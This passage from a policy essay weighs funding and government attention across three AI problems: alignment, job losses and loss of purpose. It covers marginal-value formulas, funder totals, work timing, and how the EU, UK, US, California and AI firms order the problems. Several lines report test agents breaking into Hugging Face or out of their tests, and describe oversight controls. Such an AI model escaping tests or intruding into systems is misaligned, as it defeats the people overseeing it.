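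A bigger difficulty is that people don't agree on what they want. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that most people can name several dystopias but hardly any utopias, and that it's hard to imagine one that would appeal even to oneself. A government that tried to settle this before acting on safety or incomes would either wait far too long for agreement or have to impose somebody's idea of a good life on everyone else.

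A more modest version doesn't require agreement about utopia. Developers and governments could ask people which tasks they would be glad to lose and which they would miss, and use the answers where there is a real choice. Sterri wants developers to build AI that makes workers more productive and gives them more control. Amodei says AI companies can steer some of their customers towards doing more with the same staff instead of doing the same amount with fewer people, although he expects competition to bring both. For a few years, this might save some of the work people value, and it can be done while others work on alignment.

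### The place of each kind of redundancy

| Place in the order | Shallow redundancy | Deep redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Suits leisure habits, which are easy to change later | Suits most of the problem, because it depends on technology that may never exist |
| Alongside the economic problem | Suits job sharing, the design of income support and schools | Offers little to work on yet |
| First | Too slow as a condition for other work, but useful when developers choose what to automate | Suits only changes that people couldn't undo |

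Shallow redundancy belongs mainly with the economic problem, because it will first affect people who lose their jobs, and the same laws and institutions will deal with both the lost jobs and the lost purpose. Income still matters more than purpose, since someone who can't pay the rent needs money first. Officials shouldn't delay payments while they work out how recipients might spend their days.

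Deep redundancy can mostly wait, because it would arrive only after people had survived the development of superintelligence and distributed enough of the wealth. By then, a superintelligence that could edit memories could presumably help with the philosophical questions too. Bostrom's best reply is that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and should not do so unprepared. That justifies a small amount of early work by people who are good at it.

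The work should concentrate on changes to the human mind. Chace recalls a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs, and is still delighted after making hundreds of thousands of them. Unlike someone with an ordinary hobby, he can no longer get bored and stop, so he may never want to change back. If such technology becomes possible, people will need rules about reversible trials and waiting periods before anyone uses it.

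## Divide money, people and attention among the problems

A foundation that has put the three problems in order still has to decide how much to give each one. A problem that needs early work may need only a little money, and the most important problem may already have so many funders that another $10 million makes little difference.

### What the next dollar achieves

Funders often estimate marginal value by multiplying three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, defines them in a way that makes the units cancel:

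- Importance is the good done for each 1% of the problem that people solve.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem they solve for each 1% increase in spending.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in spending that one extra dollar brings.

Written as fractions, the product is:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more spending) × (% more spending / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

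The long wave of unemployment in the earlier comparison would cause a loss of 2.1 billion wellbeing-years. Suppose people spend $100 million a year preparing for it, and doubling that spending would prevent 1% of the harm. The $100 million and the 1% are both invented.

1. Preventing 1% of the harm saves 21 million wellbeing-years.
2. Spending 1% more prevents roughly 0.01% of the harm.
3. One extra dollar raises spending by 0.000001%.

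Multiplying the three factors gives 0.21 wellbeing-years per dollar. If others already spent $1 billion a year and doubling that still prevented 1% of the harm, an extra dollar would save a tenth as much.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, then adds up the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only if the totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. It considers a gap of three points, or about thirtyfold, more of a close call. A ministry could therefore use the method to identify very large differences between problems, but not to decide whether safety deserves twice as much as unemployment.

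People can also change the result by redefining the problem. *ITN 201*, a guide to the method's pitfalls, warns against using a broad definition to measure importance and a narrow one to measure spending. For example, someone could count the loss of purpose across a whole country as the harm but count only a few philosophers as the people working on it. The problem would then look far more neglected than it is, because schools, sports clubs and churches also help people find purpose.

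Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that in practice it varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000, much less than importance or neglectedness. If so, an analyst who knows little about tractability can still usefully rank problems by the other two factors. But this doesn't help with a problem on which extra work achieves nothing, and some people believe alignment is such a problem.

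### When returns come in thresholds

The formula works best when each extra dollar achieves about as much as the last one, or slightly less. Suppose that two laws would each save 100 million wellbeing-years, and that each needs a campaign costing $10 million. A foundation that splits $10 million between them gets neither law. The formula is also misleading here, because the first dollar spent on either campaign achieves nothing, while the full $10 million spent on one campaign would save 10 wellbeing-years per dollar.

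The foundation should compare complete campaigns and pay for one in full or for neither. If other donors have already given $9 million to one of them, the last $1 million will secure the law. That campaign is then by far the better choice, although it is less neglected and would usually rank lower under the method.

Thresholds matter less when nobody knows where they are. If the campaign could cost anything up to $20 million, with every amount equally likely, each $1 million adds five percentage points to the chance of success. 80,000 Hours scores uncertain projects this way, counting a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. It expects diminishing returns to be the norm across a whole problem, but thinks increasing returns are more common within single organisations.

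Income support has a clear threshold, since nobody gets paid until a law passes. Alignment may have one too, because a superintelligence that is almost aligned could still be fatal. But nobody knows how much research would be enough, so it is reasonable to treat each project as adding a little to the chance of success.

### Who pays for what now

The most recent figures for AI safety funding come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of grantmakers updated on 1 November. Its entries add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

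| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its public list of grants is incomplete |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | It hasn't published a list of its AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | The target comes from a deleted recruitment page |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The plan also covers other causes |
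| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | The target comes from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | The recommended grants may still change |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Several entries are estimates |

Manifund, itself one of the smaller funders, describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and they can change a lot in a few months. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and some large grants cover several years. But the list covers only grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

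Even so, spending has probably about tripled in a year. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) calculated in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that Jones's optimum for the United States was at least 3,000 times what the whole world spent in 2024. The 2026 total is still less than 1% of that optimum.

Estimates of the number of people are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance. The count relies partly on guesses about how many of an organisation's staff work on safety, and one reader thought it was much too low. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated "a few thousand people", but this covers everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI, so the two figures are compatible. Neither shows how many people work on alignment alone.

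Money for the other two problems is harder to add up because the total depends on what counts as work on AI. Unemployment insurance helps people who lose their jobs to AI, but it would exist anyway. 80,000 Hours would not count such indirect effort when judging how neglected a problem is. It would instead score the problem as less tractable, since others will already have tried many of the promising ideas. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on the economic effects of AI but has not said how much it will spend. Anthropic's promised fund for the public could greatly increase the total. At the company's valuation when it listed, 5% of its shares would be worth about $100 billion, more than fifty times this year's safety grants, though helping workers is only one of the fund's possible uses.

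The problem of purpose after work rarely has its own budget. The closest match among safety funders may be the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which has €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It covers AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour, as well as loss of control, cybersecurity and several other topics. Manifund doesn't report how much each topic will get.

The organisations that use this method put catastrophic risks first. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, writes that 80,000 Hours considers the challenges from advanced AI the most pressing problems in the world. She calls widespread unemployment a serious possibility with severe consequences, but thinks that focusing on it misses "an even bigger story", the rapid transformation of society. 80,000 Hours judges importance mainly by the effect on future generations, so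 a labour ministry that answers to people alive today could get a different ranking from the same method.

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, has followed a similar order in its funding. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. AI safety is still one of about a dozen areas it funds, and took roughly a third of its giving in 2025.

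This growth makes safety less neglected. If each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, an extra dollar now does about 30% as much good as it did in 2025. That lowers safety's score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only one point. A funder who was confident last year that safety came first has little reason to change the ranking, but one who thought the ranking was close should reconsider it.

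### A worked allocation

80,000 Hours thinks the returns from working on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. That amount, here called the problem's weight, combines the problem's importance with its tractability.

With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the problem's weight divided by what people already spend on it. In the best split, an extra dollar does the same good on every problem, since otherwise moving a dollar from one problem to another would do more good. Each problem's share of the budget must therefore equal its share of the total weight. For example, if two problems have weights of 3 and 1, a $100 budget should give $75 to the first and $25 to the second, because 3/75 equals 1/25.

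Suppose alignment has a weight of 100, economic disruption 30 and purpose 10. Alignment keeps its full weight. The other two lose value if a catastrophe happens (p) or if people would have solved them later anyway with AI's help (d), so their weights shrink by the factors 1 − p and 1 − d. With p at 20%, and d at 50% for economic disruption and 80% for purpose, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Economic disruption: 30 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12.
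2. Purpose: 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6.
3. The total weight is 100 + 12 + 1.6 = 113.6.
4. The shares are about 88%, 11% and 1%.

The table shows how the shares change with other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Alignment | Economic disruption | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 20%; d = 50% and 80% | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| p = 5%; d = 20% and 50% | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| No discounts | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| First row, but d = 50% for alignment too | 79% | 19% | 3% |
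| First row, but alignment's weight is 20 | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| First row, but alignment's weight is 400 | 97% | 3% | 0.4% |

The weights matter more than the discounts. Removing both discounts lowers alignment's share from 88% to 71%, while a weight of 20 lowers it to 60%. A funder should therefore spend more time asking what doubling alignment research would achieve than arguing about whether p is 5% or 20%.

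But p can also affect alignment's weight, which the first two rows don't account for. If doubling safety spending removes a fixed fraction of the risk, it does four times as much good when the risk is 20% as when it is 5%. So if alignment's weight is 100 at 5%, it would be 400 at 20%, as in the last row.

The low weight for purpose also needs justifying. In the earlier comparison, a loss of purpose across the country, if certain to happen, was worse than a 5% risk of catastrophe. A weight of 10 therefore assumes that the loss is unlikely, or that doubling the work on it would prevent only a small part of it. Both assumptions are plausible, but no measurements support either.

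Small errors in the split do little harm. If the first row is right and the foundation uses the second, it does as much good as it would have done with the right split and 3% less money. But an equal three-way split would do only as much good as the best split of half the budget.

The example can't settle the dispute between sequencing and parallel work, because it assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first few dollars so valuable that every problem gets something, however small its weight. If returns didn't diminish at all, the whole budget should go to alignment. If a problem needs a minimum amount before money helps, a small share may achieve nothing. Purpose's share of a $10 million budget is about $140,000, which might not pay for a decent trial. The calculation also ignores links between the problems. For example, angry voters might make AI regulation harder.

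### Counting what others already spend

The shares apply to everybody's spending together, so a single funder shouldn't simply copy them. Suppose the world spends $1.85 billion on safety, $100 million on preparing for economic disruption and $5 million on purpose. The first figure is close to Manifund's total, and the other two are invented. The first row's weights then give these values for an extra dollar:

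| Problem | Weight | Current spending, in millions | Weight ÷ spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 100 | $1,850 | 0.05 |
| Economic disruption | 12 | $100 | 0.12 |
| Purpose | 1.6 | $5 | 0.32 |

A foundation with $10 million should give about $8.5 million to purpose, $1.5 million to economic disruption and nothing to alignment, even though alignment should receive 88% of the world's total spending on the three problems. If the world instead spent $1 billion on economic disruption and $100 million on purpose, the foundation should give all $10 million to alignment.

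This is a good reason for the foundation to find out who else is funding each problem before it decides. It does little to justify rushing to fund work on purpose, because the formula is least reliable when spending is close to zero. At zero, the formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. To avoid this, 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem already gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

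### Which resources really compete

Two problems compete for money only when a funder is willing to fund both. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, for example, offers new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, but automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risk. An economist with a plan for income support couldn't win that money, so her plan takes nothing from alignment. She also wouldn't be competing with alignment researchers if she applied to a labour foundation that would never fund their work.

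Budgets can also grow. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and Manifund puts the 2025 total above $1 billion. Giving must therefore have risen by at least $330 million, while commitments to AI safety rose by $183 million, so Coefficient's other causes together apparently got more money too.

Coefficient is advertising for founders, which suggests that its safety work needs people with workable plans as well as money. Small projects still go unfunded. When the platform grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million this year, it received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 received money.

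People are harder to move than money because skills differ. 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Suppose a labour economist could do 10 units of useful work a year on income support, but only 1 on alignment. Even if a unit of alignment work were worth five times as much, she would do twice as much good on income support. A machine-learning engineer with the opposite skills would do more good on alignment. 80,000 Hours recommends that large groups ask what the best overall allocation would be and which members have a comparative advantage in each area.

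Some economists could still contribute to alignment. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* points to contract theory, which studies how to motivate an agent whose actions the principal can't fully observe. A well-known result is that contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of what it produces work best when the principal doesn't know what the agent can do. The proof assumes that no action can seriously harm the principal. An AI agent might cause a catastrophe, so somebody has to work out the best arrangement without that assumption. A contract theorist might do this well, but an expert on unemployment insurance probably wouldn't.

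Training can move people between problems over a longer period. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Switching makes sense for a 25-year-old programmer, who has decades to use the new skills, but less sense for a senior labour economist, who would give up expertise needed for the economic transition.

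Political time is the most clearly limited of these resources, since no amount of money would let the labour ministry take on a second bill. But a science ministry may be able to take on its own bill, and its staff couldn't easily design unemployment benefits anyway. The two ministries compete only for votes in parliament and the head of government's attention.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries

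Critics of existential-risk campaigns often claim that talk of extinction draws public attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were or how much impact they would have.

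The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The corresponding rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allow for the many hypotheses they tested.

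One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, those who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Across all groups, people considered immediate harms, including job losses, more likely than existential ones.

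The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about jobs or bias. They are much weaker evidence about politics, because participants came from a paid online panel and answered straight after reading a few headlines in 2024, whereas a campaign may last for years. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, whereas editors and ministers have to choose which harms to put on the front page or in a bill. Hoes claimed only that the debate about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich.

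Attention to jobs might help safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, argue that campaigns about extinction haven't mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern about AI. Safety campaigners could therefore choose to talk about jobs, although worried workers won't necessarily demand rules that make AI safer.

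### When an hour of work does most good

A year of work can be worth far more at one time than at another. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives several reasons to work earlier and one to wait, which Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so early researchers may study the wrong risk or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought this could make specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

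The reasons to work early apply to particular kinds of work:

- Changing course helps more the sooner people do it, for example if a whole field is training the wrong specialists.
- Skills and better organisation pay off for longer when people acquire them early.
- Recruitment and fundraising can multiply. Ord thought one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
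- Some work consists of stages that can't overlap. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mostly on strategy, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. The case for direct work is stronger when there is less time. Suppose an hour of recruitment produces half an hour of useful work every year until the danger arrives. If AI can build its own successor by the end of 2028, as Clark thinks more likely than not, the hour produces only about one hour of work. If the danger arrives in October 2032, it produces nearly three hours, and if it arrives in 2047, about ten. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that AI as capable as people in all areas could easily be more than a decade away, so he would presumably still see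 a good deal of value in growth.

One reader of the 2014 essay offered a counterargument that applies even if nobody knows when AI will arrive. If it might arrive in 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after the first 20, then early researchers' work is most valuable if AI arrives in 10, because few others will have worked on the problem by then. Another reader thought direct research was the best way to recruit, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk. Ord partly agreed in the essay itself, accepting that some early research is useful for testing whether a risk is credible and for attracting academics.

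In January 2026, one reader thought the movement around these risks should have put more into growth and less into research, because it still lacked the talent and influence needed to address the problems. The complaint is plausible but hard to test. Without the early research, new people might have had less to join.

Nearsightedness now affects the three problems differently. Alignment researchers can study systems that have already broken out of their tests, so they have less reason to wait than they had in 2014. An income support programme goes through stages that can't overlap, so hiring twice as many officials wouldn't halve the five years it takes. Ord was least certain about this argument for starting early, but it fits a benefits system better than it fits most research. Nearsightedness is worst for deep redundancy, so money for that problem would do the most good by training a few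 people who could change their plans, or even their subject, as the problem became clearer.

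## How governments and AI companies have ordered the problems

Few governments or AI companies publish a ranking of AI risks, but their actions partly show their priorities. Legal duties backed by fines and offices with staff and budgets are better evidence than promises or speeches. Deadlines are also useful evidence, since governments usually set dates for things they want done soon.

All of these signs can mislead. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but the deadline is short because a definition is quick to write. Governments also had unemployment benefits long before concerns about AI, so a country without an AI jobs law may still spend far more on unemployment than on AI safety. Some priorities are also secret. The federal framework for reviewing the most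 capable models is voluntary and unpublished, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to change that.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Body | Binding on safety | Binding on AI and jobs | Voluntary | Purpose after work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | Rights for platform workers; rules on AI that hires or manages people, not yet in force | Code of Practice | Absent |
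| United Kingdom | No law specific to the most capable models | No law specific to AI job losses | Model testing; data sharing by companies | Only as "meaningful employment" |
| United States (federal) | Orders to federal agencies | No law specific to AI job losses | White House accord | Absent |
| California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and new auditing laws | No firing by AI alone | – | Absent |
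| Anthropic and OpenAI | Only what the law requires | Only what the law requires | Their own safety frameworks and economic proposals | In essays, not in commitments |

### The European Union

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies to evaluate general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The law defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

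The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) describes one way to comply. It is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to meet the legal duties some other way. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), every signatory must assess four risks:

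1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
2. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
3. Large-scale cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives "economic security", "public mental health" and "concentration of power" as examples. A company could therefore conclude that its model threatens mass unemployment, and it would then have to reduce that risk. But the company judges its own model, and it could fairly argue that cheaper, less capable models would replace many of the same workers. Unemployment would then not be specific to the most capable models, however much harm it did.

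Employment has a firmer place elsewhere in the EU AI Act, among the "high-risk" uses of AI. These include using software to filter CVs, allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or help decide whom to dismiss. They are classed as high-risk because they can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights, according to the Act's *Recital 57*. The European Commission reads the category broadly, according to *Employment Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. One of the Commission's examples is a system that helps an employment agency choose which jobseekers to refer to employers.

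These rules protect people from bad decisions by AI, but not from losing their jobs to it. The high-risk rules would cover an AI system that the insurer used to score its claims handlers so it could dismiss those with the lowest scores, but they would not protect anyone's job if the insurer bought AI to process all the claims and then closed the office.

The EU's dates seem to put safety first, since the duties for the most capable models came into force in August 2025 and those for high-risk employment systems will apply only from December 2027. However, the second date was August 2026 until the EU postponed it this summer, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), largely because the technical standards weren't ready. The gap is therefore only weak evidence of what European politicians think matters most.

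Some workers already have stronger protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. The directive covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders, and gives them the right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

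Workers in conventional jobs have less protection. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that no existing EU law covers every system that manages these workers, and that an employer can obey the privacy rules while setting unreasonable targets. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to ban intrusive surveillance and guarantee independent human review. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, rather than be told about it shortly before it is installed. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament had already asked the Commission to act.

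AI at work is one of five priority areas for the Quality Jobs Act, but the European Commission hasn't confirmed whether it will propose one law or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* reports that the Commission was still preparing its proposal this month. The proposal would not be binding until the Parliament and member states agreed on it.

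None of these measures would pay the claims handler an income. Member states control most taxes and benefits, so this doesn't show that the EU considers her income unimportant. A full ranking of Europe's priorities would also have to take in the 27 national budgets.

### The United Kingdom

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and its first unit for AI and work in January 2026. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. The institute can test models and publish its findings, but it cannot stop a release.

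The AI and the Future of Work Unit had the different job of monitoring the labour market and advising on when new policies should begin, according to Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published on the day of the unit's launch, concedes that the evidence doesn't yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

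In a February debate recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2026), Lord Pitkeathley worried that the government hadn't tested a scenario in which AI displaces workers faster than new jobs appear. The minister said the government was planning for all possible outcomes to ensure "continued access to meaningful employment".

By June the unit had become part of a larger AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department. It will build the kind of scenarios Pitkeathley wanted. More than 20 large employers have agreed to share data on how they use AI, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) makes clear that the institute doesn't set policy. It is modelled on the AI Security Institute and, like that institute, can warn ministers but can't require them to act.

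Founding dates and AI budgets show which problem British ministers thought needed a new institution, not which one they thought was larger. Britain set up an institution for AI safety more than two years before it set one up for jobs. The government gave the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million, while the UK government's *Free AI training for all* announced £27 million for local technology jobs, courses and traineeships. But these sums cover different periods, and the government spends far more than either of them every year on benefits for people out of work.

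British ministers may rank economic growth above both AI safety and managing economic disruption. The foreword to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) says the government wants to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. It argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust its safety and get support through the changes, which makes safety and support conditions for adoption. In July, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department as a separate body and created an AI taskforce that reports to him, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). The taskforce's remit, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is to transform public services and unlock growth.

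The British arrangements came close to covering purpose. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, says it called in 2025 for a government unit to connect AI policy with employment, skills and wellbeing. The AI Economics Institute's mission covers productivity, labour markets and growth, but not wellbeing. The trade union Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026) reports that the earlier unit's programme recognised work as fundamental. That is a reason to keep people in work, but it gives little guidance on how they should live without it.

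### The United States

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 deals only with safety. Trump and six executives signed it, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking into systems.
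2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The first layer directly addresses July's failure, when agents in a test broke into Hugging Face. But the accord can't be enforced in court, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could hire different auditors, use different tests and both report success. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that governments might later turn the steps into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

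The federal government's binding measures are mostly instructions to its own agencies. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, gives officials 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets this order and a memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards caution, though both also aim to speed up the use of AI.

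Members of Congress have proposed more ambitious measures, but a draft is much weaker evidence of priority than a law. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, refers to the "catastrophic risks" of models. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, but would not pay anyone who lost a job. The reports would help researchers separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, although employers might not know or admit why they cut a job.

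### California

California has gone further than the federal government on both safety and work. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The Act doesn't apply to a wave of unemployment, which could cost far more than $1 billion but isn't an incident of this kind.

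In September 2026 the state added laws on auditing AI and banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban has the same gap as the EU's employment rules, because an insurer could still replace every claims handler with AI as long as a human manager made the decision. The ban is worth having because it will protect some people from an unfair algorithm, but it won't slow automation much.

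California adopted these laws together, so we can't tell from a founding date or a deadline which problem it puts first. Legislators may simply have passed what they could. Requiring a human decision costs the state very little, whereas income support for displaced workers would need new taxes. The state's choices may not last, because a White House legislative proposal (2026) would override state AI laws if Congress passed it.

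### Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies concentrate on a few severe dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to dangerous abilities. Neither company has a rule to delay a model that would put too many people out of work.

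Both policies began as voluntary promises, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. California's law makes the promises somewhat more binding because a company has to follow the plan it publishes. But the company can still change its plan if it publishes the new one with an explanation, so the law mainly makes changes public.

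On jobs, the companies offer data and ideas. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the tasks people give to its models. In *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), the company also grouped possible government policies by how severe the disruption turns out to be:

| Disruption | Examples of policies |
|---|---|
| Any level | Grants for training; tax incentives to keep and retrain workers |
| Moderate | Special help for displaced workers; taxes on computing power or AI output |
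| Fast and severe | Public funds that own part of the AI industry; new kinds of taxation |

Anthropic presented these as ideas to explore, not as positions it would campaign for. The order makes sense for measures that governments can introduce quickly, such as a tax on computing power, which would be unnecessary if no crisis came. It works badly for public ownership, which becomes harder to arrange the longer governments wait.

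OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund and trials of a shorter working week. A shorter week resembles the job sharing that might protect people's mental health, but OpenAI presents it as a way to share the gains from AI. Almost everything in both documents is work for governments. The companies therefore treat safety as partly their own responsibility but leave unemployment mostly to others. That is reasonable for benefits and taxes, which no company can run, but less so for decisions the companies control, such as whether to design products that assist workers or replace them.

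Purpose after work comes up only in essays by the companies' leaders, such as Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and neither company has made a commitment that depends on it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists advising governments give jobs a more prominent place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

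- **Malicious use** includes criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** include unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** include effects on labour markets and on human autonomy.

Four of these eight risks correspond closely to the four that signatories of the EU's Code must assess. The Code leaves out labour markets and autonomy, probably because the EU wanted risks that a company could find by testing a model before release. Its list is therefore partly a ranking by what developers can measure. A developer can test whether its model helps someone make a weapon, but no laboratory test will show how many claims offices will close.

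Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how much work AI will automate. They found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for beginners in occupations exposed to AI, which agrees with the payroll evidence. They don't rank the eight risks or recommend policies, so listing the risks together doesn't mean they are equally important.

The discussion of autonomy comes closer to purpose than any of the five cases, but it deals with whether people can make informed choices of their own. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and a small share of people who use AI companions become lonelier.

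### What the public and experts worry about

The U.S. public is much more worried than AI experts about job losses. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss, compared with 25% of the experts. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

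In the survey that produced the 5% and 10% estimates of existential risk, Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The table compares the answers.

| Survey | Sample | Measure | False information or political chaos | Jobs or inequality | Nearest item to purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, public | 5,410 American adults, 2024 | Extremely or very concerned | 66% | 56% | 57% (less connection between people) |
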